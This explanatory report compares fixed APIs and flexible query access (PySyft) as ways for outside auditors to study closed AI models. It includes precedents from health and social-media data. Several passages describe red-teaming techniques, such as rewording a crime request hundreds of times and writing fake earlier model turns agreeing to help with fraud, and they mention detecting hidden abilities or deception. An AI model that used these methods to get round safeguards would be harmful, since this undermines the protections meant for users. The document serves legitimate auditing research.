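# How outside researchers get access to closed AI models: fixed APIs and flexible query access

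## Why outside researchers need access, and the routes they have

External access to a closed AI model is any arrangement that lets people outside an AI company study a model that the company keeps on its own servers. Most leading models are closed. Anyone can use them through a chat page, and other firms can build products on them, but outsiders cannot download them, read the logs of users' queries, or search the data they were trained on. A model's owner is the company that holds the model, its logs and its training data, and decides who may query it. An external researcher is anyone outside the owner who studies the model, and is called an auditor or evaluator when checking a claim or a risk.

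An owner's staff can put almost any question to their own model and get an answer. Outsiders cannot, so they mostly have to take the owner's word. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data remotely, gives two reasons to let outsiders in. They can check the owner's claims (validation), and they can ask important questions that the owner missed (coverage).

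According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers often do not disclose what data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but it can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many of the details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. It also argues that developers cannot do the checking alone, because the company that judges whether a model is safe to release is also in a hurry to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. It points out that when British and American government institutes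 tested models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

A recent case shows what an outside check can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, including a section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Other checks have relied on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed a different section of the same report for METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication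 but did not use it.

### What there is to study

A model is a computer program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification or, in the case of a chatbot, new text. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are made of many small connected units arranged in layers. The weights are the numbers that set how strong each connection is. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and afterward they stay the same from one input to the next. Anyone with a copy of the final weights and enough computers can run the model. Activations are the numbers that the network computes inside its layers while it processes an input, so they change with every input.

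Users rarely interact with a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (their example is GPT-5) from the system a company builds around it (ChatGPT), which adds a chat page, web access and other software. Many systems also have filters that block certain inputs or outputs. A usage log is the stored record of users' prompts to a deployed model and its responses.

Outside software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. An endpoint is one type of request that the server accepts, with fixed inputs and a fixed output format. A typical endpoint takes a passage of text and returns the model's reply.

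This report also distinguishes evaluations from audits, though writers on AI often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation measures some property of a model or system, such as its ability to find security holes in software. An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system meets a standard or keeps to a stated policy. Brundage and colleagues define a "frontier AI audit" more strictly, as one that tests the company's claims, judges its practices and must be based on non-public information.

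A company can run a powerful model internally for months and never sell it, so tests of the public product would miss it entirely. An auditor may therefore want information about the company itself, such as how it guards its weights against theft or who can stop a release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for this kind of information, along with training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal evaluations.

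Usage logs are especially hard to get. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) that they knew of no model provider that had made its interaction data widely available, or even privacy-preserving information about it. Researchers had to rely on conversations that users had volunteered.

Even a model's owner doesn't know some of its effects. OpenMined gives the example of a streaming service that recommends a film at bedtime and never learns whether the viewer slept badly. A hospital or a school might hold the missing data, and then a researcher needs both that institution and the model's owner to cooperate.

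### How far into the model a researcher can see

Researchers classify access to the model itself using categories from software testing. With black-box access, they choose inputs and see only outputs. An evaluator might word a request for help with a crime in two hundred different ways and count how often the model complies.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probability the model gave each possible next word. Suppose a model refuses a request all twenty times a researcher sends it. The probabilities may show that each reply had a one in a hundred chance of starting with "Sure", which twenty tries would usually miss.

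White-box access gives evaluators a model's weights and activations and lets them fine-tune it, which means training it further. They can fine-tune a model on a dangerous task to find out whether it was already capable of the task but refusing to do it.

The line between grey-box and white-box access is not sharp. Casper and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box and full access to them as white-box, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Casper and colleagues also add a category that is more useful for designing access, "de facto white-box" access, in which the researcher can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. According to their table of techniques, this allows every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning experiment that full white-box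 access allows. If they are right, an owner can permit deep study of a model without handing it over, though problems of engineering and trust remain.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum that an auditor should have, because querying an AI system repeatedly is easy and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues do not dispute this, but they object that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor finds only what the chosen prompts reveal. They add that an auditor who sees only the final output cannot distinguish the effects of a filter from the behavior of the model behind it. Black-box access is nevertheless often what evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators still tend to receive limited access, little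 technical information and days rather than weeks to do the work.

### Four routes

OpenMined compares three established ways of letting an outsider study a private model or dataset, and proposes a fourth. The comparison is a useful overview, but OpenMined develops PySyft, the software for the route it recommends.

Open release means publishing the model or the data for anyone to download. Researchers can then run any test they can think of on their own machines without asking permission, but the owner cannot take the files back. OpenMined considers open release unworkable for most commercial systems, even under confidentiality agreements, because an owner can hardly control what people do with information once they have it.

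On-site work brings the researcher to the data. OpenMined's example is the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. A vetted researcher enters the building without any electronics, analyses the sensitive data on a secure computer, submits code to a staff analyst and leaves without taking anything away. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends the researcher the result. This route allows almost any question, but the researcher has to travel, someone has to host them, and the vetting takes time.

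According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. Such deep access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

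A fixed API offers only endpoints that the model's owner has built in advance. Researchers can send requests remotely, and each additional request costs the owner very little. However, researchers can make only the kinds of requests that the endpoints allow.

OpenMined proposes flexible query access, in which the owner publishes mock data with the same format as the private data but made-up values. The researcher writes code against the mock data and submits it, and the owner decides whether to run it on the private data and release the result. The researcher can ask nearly any question, as on site, but learns only what the owner has approved, as with an API. Because the researcher never sees the real asset, OpenMined concedes that in the simplest set-up they have to trust that the owner loaded the genuine log or model. A fixed API requires the same trust. When Reuel and colleagues surveyed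 the field, they found preliminary work on protocols for this kind of secure evaluation, but a lack of applications or established best practices.

### Where "structured access" came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the idea behind both fixed APIs and flexible query access. AI developers had been debating what to publish and what to withhold. OpenAI, for instance, at first released only the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2, reasoning that people could do less harm with them. Shevlane considered this a crude approach because the smaller versions were worse at everything.

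OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private and let approved users send requests through an API. This allowed it to set rules, watch for breaches and cut people off. Shevlane argued more generally that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly when they screen each order before making it.

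The idea is closely related to "structured transparency", which concerns who may learn what. Andrew Trask, a co-author of OpenMined's guide, helped define that concept. Shevlane's chapter also describes an early form of flexible query access. It suggests that a researcher could upload a tool for analysing a model's internals, and the developer could run the tool and send back the results. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the chapter, compares this to privacy-preserving analysis of health records and mentions a collaboration in which Twitter would open its models and datasets to outside audit through OpenMined.

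One objection to structured access is that it leaves power with the developer, who may have commercial reasons to refuse access. Shevlane accepted that it does so by default, but answered that governments or independent bodies could take over these decisions, or require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, cite structured access as an academic idea that shaped both research and policy debate.

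### A claim about scale, and three questions to try it on

OpenMined claims that fixed APIs scale well when researchers all ask the same kind of question, but badly when they ask different kinds. Once an endpoint exists, more people can use it at little extra cost. When no endpoint can answer a question, the owner's software engineers have to build a new one, and if every research project brings such a question, the owner has to keep hiring engineers.

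OpenMined bases this argument on how software gets built and gives no figures for it. The argument also leaves out the cost of paying someone at the company to read the code that researchers submit under flexible query access. Whether the claim favours one design over the other depends on how much researchers' questions differ. The comparison should count question types, where a type is a group of research questions that one endpoint can answer by changing its inputs. Three examples show how questions can differ.

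**Does the model refuse one group of users more often than another?** A researcher can send the same request many times, changing only a detail that marks the user as old or young, and count the refusals for each group. This needs only an endpoint that takes text and returns text. The same test works for nationality or religion, so all of these count as one type of question.

Only the usage log can show researchers how often toxic answers reached real users last month. Fresh prompts cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what people actually asked. But a log is no help in studying a model that has no users yet, or a danger that no user has triggered. OpenMined therefore goes too far when it treats logs, as a general rule, as the best evidence of a model's influence on the world and test prompts as largely speculative.

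Researchers can't tell from a model's reply alone whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it. They need to analyze the activations to learn whether the network represents the statement as it does other falsehoods, and an endpoint that returns only text doesn't provide those activations.

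## Fixed APIs: what can be asked and what comes back

Much of the outside research on closed models uses the same commercial APIs that software companies use to build products, according to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which draws on interviews with researchers and a comparison of six developers' policies. These APIs were not designed for audits, but a researcher with a credit card can start using one the same day.

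### One request from start to finish

The researcher first opens an account, accepts the developer's usage policy and receives a key, a secret string that ties each request to the account. In *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, Anthropic says people can do this without contacting the company if Anthropic offers the service in their country.

A request is a short block of text that names a model, contains the prompt and caps the length of the reply. In the example from Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the model is Claude Opus 5, the prompt is "Hello, Claude" and the cap is 1,024 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Researchers can add standing instructions, which take precedence over the user's message, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. They can usually also set how much the model should reason before it answers.

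Anthropic's API keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the researcher resends the whole conversation each time. The researcher can make up the model's earlier replies, for example by writing both sides of a conversation in which the model has already agreed to help with a fraud, and then see what it does next.

Outsiders see little of what happens on the server. The developer may insert instructions ahead of the user's prompt and add filters, web search and sometimes a second model, according to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. The model generates its reply one token at a time. It gives every possible next token *i* a score zᵢ, and the server typically picks token *i* with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. When T is close to zero, the server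 nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher values the choice is more random. Developers can also use other selection rules, and Michaelov and colleagues note that developers of closed APIs generally don't disclose which they use.

Many current models also write out some reasoning before the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

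The reply to the message "Hello, Claude" contains the text "Hello!", a code for why the model stopped, and a count of the tokens (12 input and 6 output). Developers charge by the token. OpenAI also charges for reasoning that the customer never sees. In one of its sample replies, this reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens. If the model reaches the length cap before it finishes reasoning, the researcher still pays but gets no answer.

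The developer may also keep a copy of the exchange. OpenAI's API has a storage setting, which is switched on in a sample reply from OpenAI. Even with storage off, every test prompt passes through the developer's servers, so evaluators can't count on keeping a test secret from the developer.

### What owners return and withhold

Every language-model API returns text. According to documentation from 2026, the APIs offer less beyond that than a researcher might expect, and in several cases less than they used to.

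OpenAI's request format still includes an option for word probabilities, but some models reject it. In a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported an error that probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning for that model and no way to turn reasoning off, so researchers probably can't get probabilities from it. Anthropic's sample replies don't include word probabilities either.

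When a developer returns probabilities, they cover only the tokens the model chose and perhaps a few runners-up. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that gives the probability of a token the researcher picks. Their example of why this matters is a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned how the physical world works should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", but its first choice may be some other word, in which case its text output won't show which of the two it gives the higher probability. Researchers can't rely on asking the model for its probabilities either, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes.

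OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold their models' full reasoning and return a summary instead. OpenAI provides the summary on request, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer can send back with the next request but can't read. OpenAI releases the full text for its open-weight models, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains, but not for the models it hosts. An auditor looking for signs of deception can't tell whether the summary omitted them.

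OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, cut off those who hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model in July, and will let nobody start a new job from January 6, 2027. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API, only as a preview on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. So outsiders can no longer easily use fine-tuning to test either company's models for hidden dangerous abilities.

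Anthropic has also dropped two settings that are useful to evaluators. Models from Claude 4.7 onward accept only the default temperature, and models from Claude 4.6 onward no longer let the customer write the first words of the model's answer. Writing those first words made multiple-choice tests easy to score. In Anthropic's own example, the customer asks for the Latin word for ant, gives three options, starts the model's reply with "The answer is (" and limits the model to one more token, so it returns a single letter. Customers can still request output in a fixed format, which partly makes up for the loss. Otherwise they have to score free text automatically, and Michaelov and colleagues describe every existing method for that as brittle and noisy.

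Some changes have instead expanded what APIs return. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers can get moderation scores (automatic ratings of harmful content) for both the prompt and the reply.

### Why one text endpoint goes a long way

An endpoint that takes text and returns text is a very general tool, because researchers choose the inputs and analyze the replies on their own computers. Each request draws a sample from a probability distribution p(y | x) over replies y to an input x. The researcher can apply any function f to those replies, such as checking whether the model refused or got a sum right, and average the results to estimate how the model behaves on x. The owner doesn't need to know what f is or build anything to support it.

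The number of samples limits what a researcher can detect. For a yes-or-no measure with a true rate r, the standard error after n independent requests is √(r(1−r)/n). Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests from users who seem young and 13% from users who seem old. With 1,000 requests for each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the three-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. Rare behavior takes many more requests to find. A researcher has to send about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs once in 10,000 tries.

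Researchers can use the same endpoint to study agents, models that act by operating other software. They describe a tool to the model, such as one that reads a company's email. When the model calls the tool, the researcher's own code returns a result. That result can be invented, so a researcher can simulate an entire office in text on a laptop.

Questions about medical advice, fraud and political bias cover different subjects but belong to one question type, so the owner builds nothing new for any of them. This matters for OpenMined's claim that fixed APIs scale badly when questions differ.

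Of the three example questions, the one about unequal refusals fits this endpoint well. It is hard to tell whether the model or a filter refused, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. The distinction hardly matters to a customer who has been refused, and a gap in refusals is still a finding about the system behind the API, although the consumer app may behave differently.

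Researchers still need the usage log to answer the question about toxic answers, because OpenAI's moderation scores let them rate only their own exchanges. The company could presumably run the same scorer over the log and publish a count, but it would have to build a new endpoint and be willing to offer it.

Researchers need activations to answer the question about false statements, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose owner provides them. A reasoning summary might contain a hint, but it is still just text from the same system.

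### What a fixed interface gives science

The endpoint costs little to use, and the price can drop quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a model for high-volume work, by 80% three weeks after releasing it. Many people can use the endpoint at once, and because they all send requests in the same format, one team can rerun another's prompts and compare results.

With a fixed API, nobody at the company has to approve each question, whereas flexible query access requires that approval by design. For an audit, this may be the fixed API's greatest advantage, because the company cannot turn down an awkward test before it happens.

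Michaelov and colleagues are nonetheless sceptical of most research on closed models. They accept it for existence proofs, which show that a system can do something, and for one-off solutions that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. They consider it adequate only in principle for measuring how well a model performs, because the model may have changed by the next run. Comparing two models also requires knowing which parts of each product produced the result. They rule out using closed models to explain internal mechanisms.

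Michaelov and colleagues set a stricter standard than some audits need. A single transcript in which a deployed system gives a user dangerous advice is evidence of a problem, even if nobody can reproduce it a month later, and they acknowledge that such findings can have immediate consequences. Claims about rates depend more on reproducibility. If an auditor reports a three-point gap in refusal rates and the company replies that it has since updated the model, neither the auditor nor a reader can tell whether the gap ever existed.

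### A model that changes under the same name

Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment that compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they stood in March 2023 with the versions OpenAI offered that June. At telling whether a number is prime, two versions of the same model differed by as much as 60%. Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment because OpenAI has retired both GPT-3.5 versions.

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company put four successive versions behind that name between early May and early August 2026. It announces these changes and recommends other models for production use, so a careful researcher can avoid relying on a name whose model will be replaced. Smaller changes are harder to avoid. On March 13, 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a bug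 in the part of the system that reads images. It told customers that they might see better results and didn't need to do anything. Anyone who had already measured how well GPT-5.4 reads images had tested a system that no longer existed. The surrounding filters change as well. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's guide to that model family, describes the company's safeguards as continuously evolving.

Dated versions, called snapshots, are more stable but temporary. OpenAI plans to shut down the GPT-5.1 snapshot of November 13, 2025 on April 1, 2027, less than seventeen months after the date in its name. In an email that a customer posted as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI gave several snapshots from March 2025 a similar lifespan. If a study takes a year to reach print, other researchers have a few months to repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a developer could solve most of this problem by letting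 users pick an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that it has done both. They know of no developer that does all three.

Output also varies when the model and prompt stay the same. Anthropic's older documentation warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero, and its newer models don't allow that setting. Evaluators therefore have to send each prompt many times and report how often each result occurs. They then run into rate limits, which developers set to cap how much an account can send in a given time. Harrington and Vermeulen found that systematic testing often requires the higher commercial limits, which can be expensive.

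### Credits, conditions and suspended accounts

Developers offset some of this cost through researcher access programmes. OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and reviews applications every three months. Applicants need an affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic also gives $1,000 in credits, for work on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It selects applicants monthly, sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and doesn't explain rejections. Academics can apply to Google for credits and higher rate limits, according to *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Google can withdraw both at its discretion, according to the copy of that page in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt*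 (2026).

These programmes make the ordinary API cheaper but add nothing to it. OpenAI's list of research interests includes how models work "mechanistically", but its credits cover only publicly available models, which don't return activations. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners outside the programme.

Harrington and Vermeulen worry that developers can use their control of these programmes to favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. That is a fair concern about subsidies, but a rejected applicant can still buy the same access. Suspension is more serious because it ends the research no matter who is paying.

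To a developer, an evaluator who sends two hundred versions of a request for help with a crime looks very much like a persistent criminal. Anthropic doesn't exempt researchers in its programme from its usage policy, and it takes action when the share of violating prompts from an organisation passes a threshold. OpenAI also holds researchers to its policies, and invites them to appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had adequate appeals processes in 2024, and recommended a fast track for researchers.

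A more ambitious remedy is a safe harbour, a promise that people who follow certain rules will not be penalised. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which Harrington and Vermeulen build on. The legal part is a promise by the developer not to sue good-faith testers, and the technical part is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Some developers already made limited legal promises to people who report vulnerabilities, but Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that these were enough to stop fear of legal action from discouraging research.

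If a developer stops enforcing its rules against self-declared testers, attackers can claim to be researchers too, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. Anthropic lets its employees request exemptions for people they already work closely with, and sends those who specialise in breaking safeguards to a bug bounty programme, which pays people for the flaws they find. This probably keeps impostors out, but it serves auditors badly, since an auditor should not work closely with the company's staff. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create a programme in which an independent body mediates researchers' access, and such a body could also vouch for testers.

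### When the owner withdraws the endpoint

A safe harbour protects the tester's account, but the owner can still remove the endpoint. Social media companies removed researchers' access on a large scale. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) traces how four platforms changed their research access between 2018 and 2024. By its figures, Twitter let people collect about 50 million tweets a day for free in 2018. It opened a special track for academics in 2021. In 2023 the company, soon to be renamed X, closed that track and ended free access. Researchers then had to pay $100 a month for 10,000 tweets or $5,000 a month for two million. Projects were abandoned halfway, and tools that other researchers depended on stopped working, including Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated.

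Reddit started charging for large-scale access in July 2023, and Pushshift, an archive that many studies had relied on, shut down. According to Burnat and Davidson, the platform Reddit later opened for researchers approved roughly a third of applications, covered only the previous six months of posts, and required Reddit's staff to review papers before publication. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is free but requires approval. Burnat and Davidson found no peer-reviewed measurement of how much research was lost overall, so the evidence of harm comes mostly from individual projects and tools.

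AI developers are in a somewhat different position from social media companies, which were giving away data they could sell. A model developer's text endpoint is its product, so closing it would mean turning away revenue. Developers don't have the same incentive to keep the extra features that researchers value. They have removed or are phasing out fine-tuning, adjustable temperature and the option to start the model's answer. In June 2026, OpenAI also announced the end of its Evals platform, a service for running tests on models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers had until October 31 to edit their existing tests, and the company scheduled the shutdown for November 30.

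## Submitting code: how flexible query access works

Flexible query access lets outside researchers query a company's usage log even if the company has built no endpoint for it. The researchers write a program using mock data, and the company decides whether to run it on the real data and release the result. PySyft is OpenMined's free Python library for this.

### A toxicity audit from start to finish

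The tutorial that OpenMined published with its guide uses a small example. The private data is a log of 100 prompts to GPT-2 and the model's replies, and an auditor wants to know how toxic the replies are.

The owner first chooses one of five set-ups, depending on its budget, how much the two sides trust each other and what auditors want to study. The tutorial uses the simplest, which covers only fixed datasets such as a log or a training set. The owner starts a PySyft server and loads the real log and a mock log with the same columns, types of values and number of rows. It also adds a description and the name of someone who can answer questions about the data.

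In the tutorial, anyone who knows the server's address can open an account. The auditor opens one and can see the description and the mock log, but not the real log. She writes a few lines of Python that score each reply with a public hate-speech classifier. She runs the program on the mock log to check that it works, though the scores themselves are meaningless. She then restricts the program to this dataset and submits it with a short explanation.

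The owner sees the auditor's name, her explanation and every line of her code, which may not match the explanation. In the tutorial, the auditor writes that her code will also measure how the replies portray people of a particular gender, race or sexual orientation, but she has switched that part off. This mismatch is harmless, but an owner who read only the explanations could approve harmful code.

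In OpenMined's outline, the owner tries the code on the mock log first, but the tutorial's commands skip this step and run it on the real log. Running a stranger's program next to private data is risky, and the command that does it has the word "unsafe" in its name. The owner then looks at the scores and, if they seem fit to release, puts them on the server for the auditor to download. The auditor gets 100 scores without seeing a real prompt or reply, and the owner knows exactly what she asked and learned.

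If six of the scores are high, the auditor can report that the classifier rated 6% of the logged replies as toxic. She doesn't need to allow for sampling error, because she measured every reply in the log. She can't tell whether the users were trying to provoke the model, but she can submit a second program that scores the prompts as well and counts how many of the toxic replies followed a toxic prompt. The owner has to review that program too, but doesn't have to build anything.

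### What is different from an endpoint

PySyft lets researchers propose their own computations, whereas with a fixed API the owner's engineers decide in advance what researchers can compute. OpenMined describes approved code as an addition to the server's API, so the researcher has in effect written a new endpoint. In the tutorial, that endpoint does only one calculation on one dataset.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, points out that a company with a fixed API can turn down an audit by citing the cost of extending the API. The company loses that excuse if the researcher writes the code, although someone still has to be paid to read it.

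People who work on site see the private data, so the owner has to trust them. A researcher who sees only released results needs less trust, and in principle the owner can approve the question without considering who asked it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that in a pilot at Dailymotion, a French video platform, neither side needed an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data.

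Larger systems of this kind nevertheless approve people as well as questions.

### Four precedents

The Dailymotion pilot was part of an initiative that the Christchurch Call started in 2022 to let outsiders study recommendation algorithms. The Call is a coalition of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. OpenMined built the software for the initiative. According to the British case study, by the end of the first phase in November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, and four external researchers had used it. Twitter was a founding partner of the initiative, but the case study lists no deployment there.

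Dailymotion's dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately favour suggestive videos. LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, which supplied the privacy software. Each row recorded the top post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations, as OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports. The pilot was a much stronger test than the tutorial because it studied algorithms in commercial use.

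OpenSAFELY, a service for studying the records of family doctors' patients in England, does similar work on a far larger scale. By the end of 2024 it covered 58 million patient records and had hosted 181 projects from 32 organisations, resulting in 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). Researchers develop their code on dummy data, and the service runs it on the real records without showing them to anyone. NHS England approves every user and project, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). The service began with research on COVID-19. A pilot running from July 2025 to March 2027 opens it to other subjects, according to Clifton Rise Family Practice's patient notice, *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*.

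TikTok offers a Virtual Compute Environment to non-profit researchers, who can't use the research API it gives to universities. TikTok's *Getting Started* describes two stages. Researchers first explore a sample of public data, then submit a script. TikTok runs the script on all of its public data and returns only aggregated results, such as averages or regression coefficients.

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers have hosted more than 600 projects using the Census Bureau's confidential data. OpenMined says an employee there runs the researcher's code. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), however, researchers run their own analyses on the real records from terminals in a secure laboratory, and staff review only what leaves the laboratory. The centers are therefore a precedent for reviewing results, but not for working from mock data. They also rely heavily on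 approving who gets access. Researchers must obtain "Special Sworn Status", and anyone who discloses confidential data faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

### Writing code for unseen data

Mock data shows a researcher the format of the real data but not its irregularities. A chatbot's log contains empty replies, replies that stop halfway, several languages and pages of pasted code. The program in OpenMined's tutorial could easily go wrong on such a log. It converts every reply to text before scoring it, so a missing reply would typically become the word "nan", a common marker for a missing value in Python. The classifier would presumably rate "nan" as harmless, making the reported toxicity rate too low without producing an error message. An auditor who could scroll through the log might notice the problem within minutes.

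People who work with medical data have the same worry. According to the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023), someone asked the OpenSAFELY team how researchers could judge the quality of messy patient records without looking at individual events. The team agreed that the records were messy, and said that its stand-in data was not really synthetic but dummy data. (Synthetic data usually imitates the statistical patterns of the real data as well as its format.)

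TikTok instead lets researchers test their scripts on a sample of real data, which should reveal more of the irregularities. But *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sample came only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, so scripts were not tested on smaller accounts. It is also unclear how much data a researcher can sample, since TikTok's guide gives the daily limit as 5,000 records in one place and 100,000 in another.

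In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner and the auditor address this problem by discussing the code by email or chat, including any features of the private data that might affect it. The Christchurch Call pilot also used a more systematic method, in which the first researcher gathered descriptive statistics from both platforms' data and the others designed their projects around those statistics. An auditor of a chatbot's log could similarly begin by asking how many replies are missing and which languages appear. These initial queries add a round of review and find only the irregularities that somebody thought to ask about.

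Crashes are harder to deal with, because error messages often quote the value that caused the error. If a Python program expects a number and finds a user's home address, the message may contain the address. An owner can prevent the leak by withholding error messages, but then the researcher has to guess what went wrong. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, complained in *Exploring TikTok’s Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)* that TikTok provided no error logs or debugging tools.

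OpenSAFELY lets researchers read error logs, but only inside its secure environment. Since December 2025 they have seen only the last 10 kilobytes of each log, usually a few hundred lines. OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* acknowledges that a researcher's code might in rare cases print a few rows of patient data, without names, in these logs. The service can accept this risk because NHS England has already approved everyone who can open them. An owner who had approved only the question, and knew nothing about the person asking it, would have much more reason to hide the log. This is a practical reason to vet people even when they never work directly with the raw data.

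### Release review

Release review is the owner's check of the submitted code, its output or both before the researcher receives anything. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes OpenSAFELY's procedure, the most clearly documented of the four. After the code has run, the researcher checks the output inside the secure environment for anything that might identify a patient, then submits a form explaining what each file shows and what has already been done to protect privacy. Two trained checkers, who have passed an exam, grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. If they ask for a change, the researcher makes it and resubmits the file.

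The checkers cannot see the underlying records either, so they rely on experience to recognise risky output, such as a table showing that one person in a small town has a rare disease.

The American centers ask researchers to do more of the preparation. Each request must include the sample sizes behind the estimates, and staff discourage requests for results that won't appear in a publication. Researchers who need only an early indication can use a faster process that releases the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. An AI company could similarly tell an auditor which group had a higher refusal rate without giving the rates.

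Waiting times for review vary. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that OpenSAFELY received 447 review requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. These figures count the time to a first response, so a researcher who has to make changes waits more than once. When reviewers timed their work on 75 requests, about 95% took less than half an hour.

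The American centers tell researchers to allow at least six weeks for results and at least one week for code. At TikTok the wait can apparently be indefinite. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, tried to use the Virtual Compute Environment to monitor TikTok before Germany's election in February 2025. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues say that the non-profit never received a results file during that work, and that TikTok gave no estimate of when one might arrive.

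Even a two-day wait would change how an auditor works. With a text endpoint, an auditor can try fifty versions of a prompt in an afternoon, using each reply to choose the next. If each request has to be reviewed first, the auditor must decide much more in advance or pack many analyses into one submission, which then takes longer to check. OpenMined's case study presents owners' ability to review code "on their own time, at their own pace" as an advantage, but it mainly benefits the owners. OpenMined also allows automatic approval, which could make routine requests much faster but requires a clear definition of what is safe to release.

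AI companies may find such a definition harder to write than medical researchers do. OpenSAFELY's checkers look for information that could identify patients, and there is formal training in how to spot it. A reviewer at an AI company would also have to judge whether a result reveals a trade secret or helps someone break the model's safeguards.

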